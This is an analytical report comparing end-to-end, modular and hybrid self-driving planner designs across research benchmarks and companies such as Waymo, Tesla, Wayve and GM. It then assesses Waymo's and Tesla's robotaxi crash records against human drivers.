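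On equal driving data, the end-to-end model beat one structured planner and lost to the other, and it needed far more data to beat both. This is roughly what we would expect if structure mainly reduces the amount of data a planner needs. The private dataset covers 203,117 hours of driving, while the nuScenes data that academic groups used to train planners such as UniAD covers about 6 hours. EMMA's predictions were still improving when Hwang and colleagues trained it on the full private dataset, while copies trained on small fractions soon began to overfit. Structured planners can therefore have an advantage in academic comparisons on a few hours of driving that wouldn't carry over to a company with a large fleet.

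EMMA's written reasoning is readable, but it isn't clear that the model uses it to steer. In a separate experiment on the private data, writing the reasoning improved planning by 6.7 per cent. On its own, naming a high-level decision, such as keeping a low speed, improved planning by 3.0 per cent, and listing the critical objects improved it by 1.5 per cent. Describing the weather and road gave no improvement. Hwang and colleagues also found no significant difference between writing the reasoning before the path and writing it after. Text written after the path can't have influenced it, so much of the benefit probably came from learning to produce the text, as with the perception targets described earlier.

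EMMA had no closed-loop result. Testing it that way would have required realistic simulated video, which Hwang and colleagues considered expensive. The model also could not use lidar or radar.

### The standings in 2025 and 2026

End-to-end systems dominate the newer leaderboards partly because hardly anything else enters. Bench2Drive was built to evaluate end-to-end driving, Waymo's challenge has "end-to-end" in its name, and the 2024 NAVSIM contest was for end-to-end models. *Lao Siji* (2026) compares one open planner from each major family on NAVSIM and three closed-loop simulators. It uses UniAD to represent modular designs, but UniAD's modules are trained together. The comparison doesn't include a conventional pipeline of separately built modules with its own perception.

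| Test | What the system receives | What its plan affects | Leading design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA routes | Sensor data or, for some planners, the true scene | The whole simulated drive | Planners with perfect perception |
| Bench2Drive | The same | The whole drive, on short routes | Rules with perfect perception; end-to-end among systems that use sensors |
| NAVSIM | Recorded sensor data | The car's own motion for four seconds | End-to-end |
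| Waymo's challenge | Recorded camera images | Nothing | End-to-end with written reasoning |

**CARLA.** Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight planners themselves on version 2.1 of the CARLA leaderboard's software. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $R$, by a penalty for infractions:

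$$DS = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ counts infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight. Four of the eight are enough to show the pattern. TF++ is an end-to-end network that uses a camera and lidar. The other three receive the true scene from the simulator: PDM-Lite follows rules, PlanT 2.0 learned by imitation from a list of objects, and CaRL learned by reinforcement from an overhead view.

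| Planner | Single traffic scenarios | Full routes | Full routes without Longest6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 55.9 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| PDM-Lite | 53.1 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 53.0 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| CaRL | 42.8 | 74.4 | 76.6 |

Atasever and colleagues infer that perfect perception helps on long drives, where a sensor-based system's errors can build up. The last column, calculated from their scores, casts some doubt on this. Most of the gap comes from Longest6, one of the four sets of routes, where TF++ covered under 5 per cent of the distance. It covered 89 per cent on another set with routes of about the same length, so distance alone can't explain the low figure. A problem in adapting TF++'s older code to the new simulator is at least as plausible an explanation.

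With that set left out, the end-to-end network scores four to six points below three planners that don't have to detect anything. Unlike in 2023, the rule-based planner has no clear lead over the learned ones. All of them do badly around obstacles such as roadworks and opening car doors, where the best average was 35.9 out of 100. A modular layout doesn't guarantee lawful driving. A learned forecaster combined with a hand-built optimiser completed 90 per cent of the routes but scored 20.4, because nobody had encoded all the traffic rules.

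Sensor-based systems also led the older official leaderboard. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn reported that a single-camera system achieved the highest route completion there, ahead of leading entries such as InterFuser, a hybrid that passes its predicted map of nearby objects to an explicit safety module.

A separate checker can fix particular weaknesses. TF++ scored only 14.6 in the scenario where an oncoming car runs a red light. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, added a component to TF++ that uses explicit traffic rules to estimate the risk of each proposed path and switches to a conventional planner when the risk is too high. Collisions in red-light-running scenarios fell by 89 per cent. The checker took other vehicles' speeds and the lane map from the simulator, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a real car.

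**Bench2Drive** also runs in CARLA, but each of its 220 routes is short and centres on a particular situation. Its training set has 2 million labelled frames covering 44 kinds of scenario in 12 towns (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). The scenarios test five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying signs (*BLUE*, 2026). Because each route centres on one event, the benchmark doesn't show whether a system can drive for long periods.

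Wizwand, a website that compiles published scores, ranked PDM-Lite first in mid-2026, with a driving score of 97.0. PDM-Lite is rule-based, but it also has perfect perception, so its lead can't be attributed to its rules. Systems that rely on sensors score lower. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 77.9 for a network that outputs steering and pedal commands directly, and 59.5 for an earlier network of that type. The new network finished 55 per cent of the routes without an infraction.

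Researchers built **NAVSIM** as a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. According to *NoRD* (2026), it contains 120 hours of real city driving, and the system being tested plans four seconds ahead from recorded sensor data. A simulator then moves the car along the plan and scores safety, progress and comfort, so a safe path can score well even if it differs from the human driver's. *SimWAM* (2026) calls this "non-reactive pseudo-simulation" because other road users follow the recording whatever the car does. The system also plans only once, so NAVSIM can't reveal errors that build up over repeated planning.

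*NTR* lists collisions, lane keeping, traffic lights and the time left before a possible crash among the components of the updated score. The original score is named after the Predictive Driver Model (PDM), the 2023 planner, and uses that planner's hand-written criteria to grade learned planners. NVIDIA (2024) reported that its end-to-end Hydra-MDP won the 2024 contest. Later contenders include SimWAM, which builds on a video-generating model, and NoRD, a vision-language model that drives without writing out any reasoning.

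**Waymo's end-to-end challenge.** Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* describes 4,021 twenty-second recordings of events that make up less than 0.003 per cent of daily driving, such as a pedestrian falling off a scooter. The system sees images from eight cameras and plans five seconds ahead. For each scene, people have rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A plan close enough to one of these earns its rating. Further away, the score falls according to

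$$\text{score} = \bar{s} \times 0.1^{\,\max(\Delta/\tau - 1,\; 0)}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the rating of the nearest path, $\Delta$ the plan's distance from it and $\tau$ the tolerance. (The calculation treats sideways and forward errors separately and uses the worse ratio.) A plan one and a half tolerances from a path rated 9 would get 2.8, but the rules raise anything below 4 to 4.

The test is still open-loop, though it is fairer to a planner that makes a good choice the human didn't. *WOD-E2E* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, presents the ratings as an alternative to measuring distance from the recording, and the two can rank systems differently. In the standings that *FROST-Drive* (2026) reports, its model came third of six by rating and last by distance.

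Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open (Waymo, *Challenges*). *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the best published score as of late October, 8.135, for a modified version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. DriveMA-4B follows with 8.079 and NTR with 8.046. NTR plans from compressed vectors that nobody can read, while Alpamayo writes an explanation before it plans. Their scores differ by less than a tenth of a point, which gives no sign that writing the explanation lowers performance much.

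Alpamayo's text does affect its driving, but the part that produces the path also has direct access to what the model saw, so the text has a bypass channel. Seo and Joa built a control for how much the text counts. The model forms its path in ten small steps, and at each one they calculate the step with the text, $v_{\text{with}}$, and without it, $v_{\text{without}}$, and then combine the two:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

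Setting $w = 1$ gives the original model and $w = 0$ removes the text. In a simulator rebuilt from real drives, removing the text reduced the open-loop error by 3.3 per cent, but the car did worse without it in closed loop. It passed 243 of 300 scenes and caused 21 collisions without the text, compared with 252 passes and 13 collisions with it. Each scene ran only once, so the difference in passes could easily be chance.

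The best result came from a small learned controller that chose $w$ at every step. It passed 262 scenes with 7 collisions. In one of Seo and Joa's examples, the text called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the original model followed it off the recorded path. The controller gave the text less weight and stayed closer to the human's route.

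## What have driving companies built, and why?

Most of the planners on those leaderboards are research models. Companies that sell or operate automated vehicles have far more driving data and can test designs on real roads, but they publish few of their comparisons between designs. They do describe the designs they chose and explain why, usually for customers, investors or regulators. These descriptions are fairly good evidence of what a company has built, but much weaker evidence that the alternatives are worse.

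### Waymo's model, step by step

By August 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a model with three learned parts and a separate check on the result. We can trace how this system would handle the pedestrian at the kerb.

A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs explicit objects, such as a pedestrian half a metre back from the road, and embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers like UniAD's queries. An embedding can learn to encode where the pedestrian is looking, which the object list leaves out. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, defended learned representations in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* on the grounds that nobody can write down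 a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

A vision-language model, which handles images and text, runs alongside the encoder and interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even though the lanes may be physically clear and geometry alone would suggest driving past. Waymo (2026) considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgement to drive alone, so the sensor fusion encoder handles quick reactions.

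A world decoder takes the output of both. It forecasts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car, along with signals for checking them. Waymo trains all three parts together. Because the full model is too large for a car, Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce its behaviour, a process called distillation, and gives them the same internal layout.

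A validation layer then checks each trajectory. Waymo describes it as a separate, AI-based system that tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. It is more complex than the simple monitor in the Simplex architecture. According to the December account, the explicit objects and road elements make on-board validation possible. The layer's independence is hard to judge from outside. If it relies on the same object list as the planner, it will also miss any pedestrian the list omits.

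A Waymo slide from a 2026 conference shows the encoder outputting both objects and sensor embeddings, so the decoder can use information that bypasses the objects. Engineers can still test the encoder separately by comparing its list of objects with what was really there.

Waymo keeps a readable description of the scene as much for other software as for human readers. Its simulator works from a compact description of objects and roads, and can generate matching camera and lidar data from it. The "Critic", a model that grades the driving, uses the same kind of description to produce feedback for training. *Understanding AI* suggests that Waymo could simply remove the sensor fusion encoder if it stopped adding much value, which would leave something close to Tesla's or Wayve's design. That probably underestimates the work involved, because the checker, the simulator and the Critic all use explicit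 objects.

### Why Waymo stopped short of a single network

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early systems, which used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and handle traffic lights. Engineers could change these quickly, but the "modular spaghetti" became unmaintainable at scale. Fewer, larger models learn what is relevant from the data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". This is close to Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, although Waymo has a reputation for hand-built structure.

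Waymo nevertheless rejects a pure end-to-end network, arguing that people can't easily understand how it reaches a decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice-president of onboard software, said Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He gave no test results, so outsiders can't tell which systems Waymo tried or how far they fell short.

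The claim fits what Waymo published about EMMA, its experimental language-model driver, which had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov had already taken the same position in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), ten months before Tesla launched its robotaxi pilot. He argued that an end-to-end model quickly produces a great demonstration or a driver-assistance system, but that handling the rarest situations requires a lot of work around the model.

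As Axios points out, Waymo gains from this argument because the safety standards it wants the industry and regulators to adopt favour a company with more than 15 years of testing. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interprets several of the ten lessons as criticism of Tesla, especially the warning that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit".

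### Tesla's case against interfaces

In a post on X on 25 October 2025, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained why the company chose an end-to-end system. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reported the post, and the blogger qwagrox reproduces his list of reasons. Elluswamy grants that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first, but argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to write as code, that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined, and that an end-to-end system scales more easily to rare situations. He adds that a single network takes a predictable time to compute each action, which matters in a moving car.

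Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, illustrated the case with two examples. In the first, a car could avoid a large puddle by entering the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane then conflicts with a rule against driving through puddles, and the right choice depends on how far the car can see. In the second, chickens cross the road and the car waits for a straggler. He joked that a modular system would need a chicken-leg detector to work out whether the bird intended to cross.

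The puddle example shows the weakness of fixed rules, but a learned planner could weigh the same options from a readable list if the list included the puddle and the visible distance. The chicken example is a better argument against the list itself because the movement of a bird's legs, like the pedestrian's gaze, is something few engineers would think to include.

Tesla's network receives camera video, the car's speed, navigation instructions and audio, and returns steering and acceleration. By Elluswamy's rough count, 30 seconds of input comes to two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two tokens. With so much input, the network can easily learn to associate braking with something irrelevant, such as branches moving in the wind. Tesla's main remedy is more data from its customers' cars, which he estimates could supply 500 years of driving every day.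 The company selects unusual events from this supply. If structure mainly reduces the amount of data a planner needs, Tesla needs it less than almost any other company.

The network does produce readable outputs. At a computer vision workshop in June 2026, Elluswamy said these include vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. He compared them to reasoning traces that help produce the right action. If the car parks too close to another, for example, engineers can check whether the network misjudged the geometry. But in February he had said Tesla can attach this reasoning during training and detach it when the car is driving. An output the car can drive without is not a step in its decision, so it fails the editing test, as PARA-Drive's side outputs do.

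The same doubt applies to the driving view that passengers see. In version 15 of Full Self-Driving, a model with one billion parameters generates it as video, according to *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026).

Elluswamy described an onboard safeguard in which two chips run copies of the same network and cross-check each other. If one chip fails, the other can take over. But both copies are likely to make the same mistake about a pedestrian, and he described no separate checker with explicit limits.

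Tesla's business depends on cameras and software being enough for driverless operation. Elluswamy counted 1.3 million vehicles with its self-driving software, and these would lack lidar if it turned out to be necessary. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the hardware cost of a Waymo vehicle at roughly ten times that of a comparably capable Tesla. According to Understanding AI, optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price, and investors like the story of a radical break with older designs, so the company may play down whatever modularity its system has.

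### Wayve and Waabi

Wayve, a London company, supplies driving software to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepted the interviewer's summary of the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic neural network in the middle. He said that attempts to combine a rule-based stack with a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity. He also called it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be so interpretable that someone could point to the single line of code behind an outcome. Modular designs don't need to meet that standard, because a list of detected objects is useful if it tells an engineer which part of the system went wrong.

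Kendall accepts that more data alone won't remove hallucinations, and that the architecture must support a safety case. The newsletter Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but found no details on how it works. In 2024 Wayve had written about an "Emergency Reflex" that could draw on extra sensors, which the newsletter said sounded a little like Waymo's sensor fusion encoder. Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions whether Wayve has an independent checker.

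Wayve's commercial reason for building a single model is that carmakers use different combinations of cameras, radar and lidar, and Kendall wants to spread the cost of one general model across all of these customers. His best example is a Nissan that journalists rode in around Tokyo, four months after Wayve first drove in the city. Dickmann (2025), an independent engineering consultant, writes in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that a morning in one of Wayve's test cars moved him from scepticism to cautious optimism. According to an announcement by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis have invested in Wayve, robotaxi trials with Uber are due to start in 2026, and people will be able to buy cars with Wayve's hands-off driver assistance in 2027.

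Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, also calls its system end-to-end. Its *Redefining safety* describes the system as trained end-to-end but "fully interpretable", so that it is possible to see exactly why it made a decision. Axios groups Waabi with Tesla and Wayve as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Yet Waabi's launch announcement, in Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled*, called the software modular, with interpretable intermediate representations. In a 2021 interview in Autonomous Vehicle International, Waabi had already dismissed both the traditional approach and the "black box" approach as unsuitable for commercial use.

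All of this is consistent if Waabi trains a modular system jointly, as Hu and colleagues did with UniAD. But "fully interpretable" is a stronger claim, and Waabi offers no evidence that the system's explanations are faithful.

Waabi (2026) markets its software as the industry's only verifiable end-to-end AI system, and reports that it drove a new model of Volvo truck without retraining, despite different sensors and controls. Easy transfer lets Waabi sell one product for several makes of truck. Waabi credits its "single AI brain", but interfaces between modules can also make transfer easier. In a modular pipeline, the planner receives a list of objects instead of raw sensor data, so a new camera mainly affects perception. If Waabi still uses readable intermediate representations, they may have contributed to this result.

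### Two designs called "compound AI"

Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers, and General Motors both use the term "compound AI", but for different designs. Mobileye uses it in *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026) for a modular architecture with separate layers for perception, decision-making and planning. Mobileye optimises each task separately and adds redundancy through several independent kinds of sensor. It argues that the system's behaviour is easier to explain and validate, and that such designs tend to fit regulatory requirements more naturally.

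Companies can also offer adjustable driving styles more easily when planning is a separate layer than when driving style is spread across a whole network. Mobileye, for example, lets carmakers adjust how their cars drive, so that one brand's cars can change lanes often and another's can merge more smoothly.

GM's version is trained end to end. Shared encoders turn the sensor data into embeddings, and a perception decoder turns those into a human-readable map and tracks of other road users (Agarwal, 2026, *Compound AI*). The trajectory generator receives both the embeddings and the readable outputs. Guardrails based on physics, drivable space and safety margins then act on the trajectory. GM can also use the readable outputs in training to reward progress and penalise collisions or crossing a road boundary.

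Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, considers guardrails around an opaque network insufficient. They improve safety, but engineers still struggle to see how the network reached its decision, and it needs as much data as before. GM therefore feeds readable perception back into the planner, but the planner also receives embeddings, so information can bypass the readable outputs, as at Waymo. Agarwal's ratings of the competing designs on data needs, ease of inspection and safety are a developer's judgements, unsupported by measurements. The design suits GM's broad product range, since the company plans to derive everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars from one system.

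### NVIDIA's two stacks, and developers in China and Japan

NVIDIA runs a learned system beside a conventional one. Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026) describes the arrangement, which the company presented in Japan in September. A classical stack and a reasoning stack each generate a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. The car therefore always has an alternative plan, but choosing between the two is difficult. NVIDIA developed its Alpamayo reasoning models for unusual situations that learned drivers handle badly, and the arbitration layer also has to select the better plan in those situations.

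The largest of these models, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and can explain its decisions in words. NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car. The small version would need separate testing to show that its explanations are as good as the large one's.

NVIDIA can profit whichever design wins, because it sells the computers that run them. It could also benefit if companies run two stacks side by side, since that takes more computing power than running one. *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI*, a post by Marks on NVIDIA's blog, promoted building Wayve's single-network approach on NVIDIA chips, and NVIDIA took part in Wayve's latest funding round.

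Momenta, a Chinese supplier that works with 26 carmakers, is moving to a world model called R7. R7 is meant to learn physical common sense and cause and effect from large amounts of real driving, and to hold that knowledge within the model rather than in explicit rules. Momenta develops one line of technology for both mass-produced cars and driverless vehicles, using data from the mass-produced cars. The parts supplier Aumovio said it gets end-to-end technology through neueHCT, a joint venture with China's Horizon Robotics. It is unclear from these descriptions which readable outputs or separate checks remain.

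Conditions in China may favour compact designs. Speakers at the summit reported that carmakers there now include navigation-guided driver assistance as standard in cars costing about 3 million yen, and that restrictions on advanced chips have pushed developers towards lighter models. Both pressures make it harder to include a second, parallel stack. Turing, a Japanese developer, also uses one model to turn camera images into driving controls, in a minivan with seven cameras, but its chief technology officer wants the model to use language as an intermediate representation so that the car can explain its decisions.

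### Is the industry converging on hybrids?

| Company | What it trains together | Readable outputs | Check on the planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Encoder, vision-language model and decoder | Objects and road elements, alongside embeddings | Separate AI-based validation layer |
| Tesla | Everything from sensors to controls | Objects, road edges, 3D scene and text, all detachable | None described; two copies of the network cross-check |
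| Wayve | One network | Not specified | "Safety expert sub-system", no details |
| Waabi | The whole system | Intermediate representations | Minimal-risk manoeuvre after a fault |
| GM | Encoders and trajectory generator | Tracks and map, which the planner uses alongside embeddings | Guardrails |
| Mobileye | Separate components, each with its own task | Results of distinct layers | Layered redundancy |
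| NVIDIA | The reasoning stack; the classical stack is separate | Written explanations | Arbitration between two paths |
| Momenta | A world model | Not specified | Not specified |

Agarwal claims that the industry is converging on designs like GM's. A PwC consultant at the September summit likewise said that combining safety rules with end-to-end AI is the mainstream approach. Understanding AI seemed to disagree in December 2025, concluding that everyone is moving towards end-to-end architectures.

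The claims are compatible if "end-to-end" refers only to how developers train a system. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov used the term that way in an interview that the newsletter quotes. By that definition, Waymo, Tesla, Wayve, Waabi and GM all build end-to-end systems. The evidence of convergence is strongest for joint training. Mobileye is the clearest exception, and NVIDIA is a partial one because it keeps its classical stack.

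Companies agree much less about readable parts. Under the broad definition given earlier, Tesla's system is a hybrid, and the claim of convergence is true but uninformative. The claim is more informative if a hybrid has to use its readable outputs, or a separate check, while the car is driving. Waymo and GM meet this narrower definition, and so does NVIDIA because of its arbitration layer. Tesla doesn't, by its own account, and Wayve has published too little to classify. Motional, another developer, has worked with MIT on making black-box networks more interpretable, but that research doesn't establish what its cars run.

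Even if driving companies converged on hybrids in the stricter sense, their systems would not necessarily be interpretable by construction. Waymo's and GM's planners both have a channel that bypasses the object list, and neither company reports how much editing the list changes the driving.

Whether a company uses a separate checker depends partly on who is responsible for the driving. In a supervised car, the driver does much of the checker's job, so a company can sell a single network without a separate checker. Waymo's cars have no driver to do that job. *Understanding AI* expects Wayve to add parts that are easier to test as it moves towards commercial service, if it hasn't already. Tesla fits this explanation less well. By June 2026 it was running robotaxis without a human supervisor in Austin, Houston and Dallas, yet Elluswamy still called the single network the correct bet.

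## Which design has the better safety record on public roads?

Waymo and Tesla now both carry paying passengers in cars with no one at the wheel. Waymo uses a hybrid design with a separate check on each path, and Tesla uses a single network, so their crash records offer the closest comparison of the two designs on public roads. Waymo's record is long enough to support firm conclusions about its own cars, but Tesla's is much shorter, and the companies differ in many ways besides architecture.

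### Waymo and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
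| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars were also in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. The human injury rate in this comparison varies greatly by location, at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

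Robotaxis sometimes drive with nobody aboard to injure, but that can't explain much of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. A study Waymo cites, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo.

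The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash wouldn't count. The serious-injury figure also depends on police reports that Waymo can't always obtain. That category has so few crashes that three more would lower the reduction from 95 to about 90 per cent.

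The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, describes its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers started with reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed between 2021 and 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates and excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without any real crash. For the remaining 736 crashes, they judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a deployed airbag as sufficient reason to call, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

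Only 22 per cent of the crashes counted as reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot reports a human rate of 4.06 in the same places and years, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6. Judging severity from written descriptions adds further uncertainty, but the researchers would have had to miss about two in every three reportable crashes for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. The human rate is probably an underestimate, because drivers often fail to report crashes that they should.

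The two comparisons give similar results for injuries, with IIHS finding 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. They seem to differ most in Austin, where IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent above the human rate, though over few miles. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles there, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's advantage seems to be smaller for minor collisions, and its weighting towards busy districts may explain some of the gap between the two sets of results.

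The types of crash suggest that Waymo's advantage comes more from avoiding collisions at intersections than from avoiding front-to-rear ones. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. Waymo's software can therefore do relatively little to prevent many of its remaining crashes.

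### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car and began running some cars without one in early 2026. The service's early crash record therefore reflects both the software and the monitors.

Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in an estimated 800,000 miles to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. It calculated that they were crashing four or eight times as often as human drivers, depending on the benchmark. Neither ratio is reliable. The higher one assumes that an average American crashes every 500,000 miles, which is roughly the total miles driven divided by the number of crashes. But Waymo points out that the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so an individual vehicle is in a crash about every 300,000 miles. By that benchmark, the robotaxis crashed about five times as often as human drivers,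 not eight.

A larger problem is that Tesla has to report minor collisions that most drivers wouldn't report. If 22 per cent of its 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, which is roughly the human rate. The true share of serious crashes was probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in 2025. The estimate is also imprecise, because three crashes in 800,000 miles are compatible with any rate from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles.

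On 22 July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that Tesla had recorded "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles without a monitor, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. He added that the only reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* responded that government documents listed at least 17 incidents by May. That count covers the whole service, and most of its miles up to then had a monitor aboard, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Elluswamy. But his "zero notable incidents" excludes the collisions with stationary Teslas. Waymo and IIHS include crashes that were somebody else's fault, so a comparable count for Tesla would include those collisions.

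Tesla's mileage has since grown quickly. It announced a million unsupervised miles on 3 September. According to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026), Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week up to mid-October, compared with Waymo's average of 3.9 million a week in the spring. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it's unclear whether these include supervised driving.

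Reported crashes have increased as well. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, puts the total at more than 40 robotaxi incidents by November. Eight involved the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-door robotaxi, which entered service in September without a steering wheel or pedals. Four of the eight involved driverless cars in Austin, and the others involved versions with controls and a human supervisor. Several were trivial, such as hitting a pothole at 5 miles per hour or being rear-ended in traffic. One at 5 miles per hour in Austin led to a minor injury and hospital treatment, and the report of another at 53 miles per hour lists the injuries as unknown. The Cybercab's crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage.

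Crash counts can also miss dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused a crash. In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The file lists four incident reports and no crashes.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose we accept that Tesla had no crashes of any importance in those 380,000 miles. If crashes happen at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of having none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

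$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

For 380,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound is 7.9 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. The record is therefore compatible with a car that crashes almost twice as often as people do or one that hardly ever crashes.

The same formula gives the chance that an ordinary human driver would have matched Tesla's result. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* puts that chance at about 35 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent with the IIHS rate, which is higher than the rate used for that estimate.

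| Event | Human rate per million miles | Chance of none in 380,000 miles | Miles without one needed to rule out the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 | 21% | 0.74 million |
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 24% | 0.80 million |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.21 | 92% | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 99.6% | 275 million |

The first three rates come from the cities in the IIHS and Waymo comparisons, and the last is a national average. Tesla passed the first two distances by September, so having no crashes up to then would have been evidence that its cars crash less often than people. Now that crashes have been reported, comparing its cars with human drivers would require Tesla to publish a full count of its driverless crashes and the matching mileage, and someone would have to sort the crashes by severity, as IIHS did for Waymo.

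The bottom row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death, whoever caused it, would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety before launch by test driving alone.

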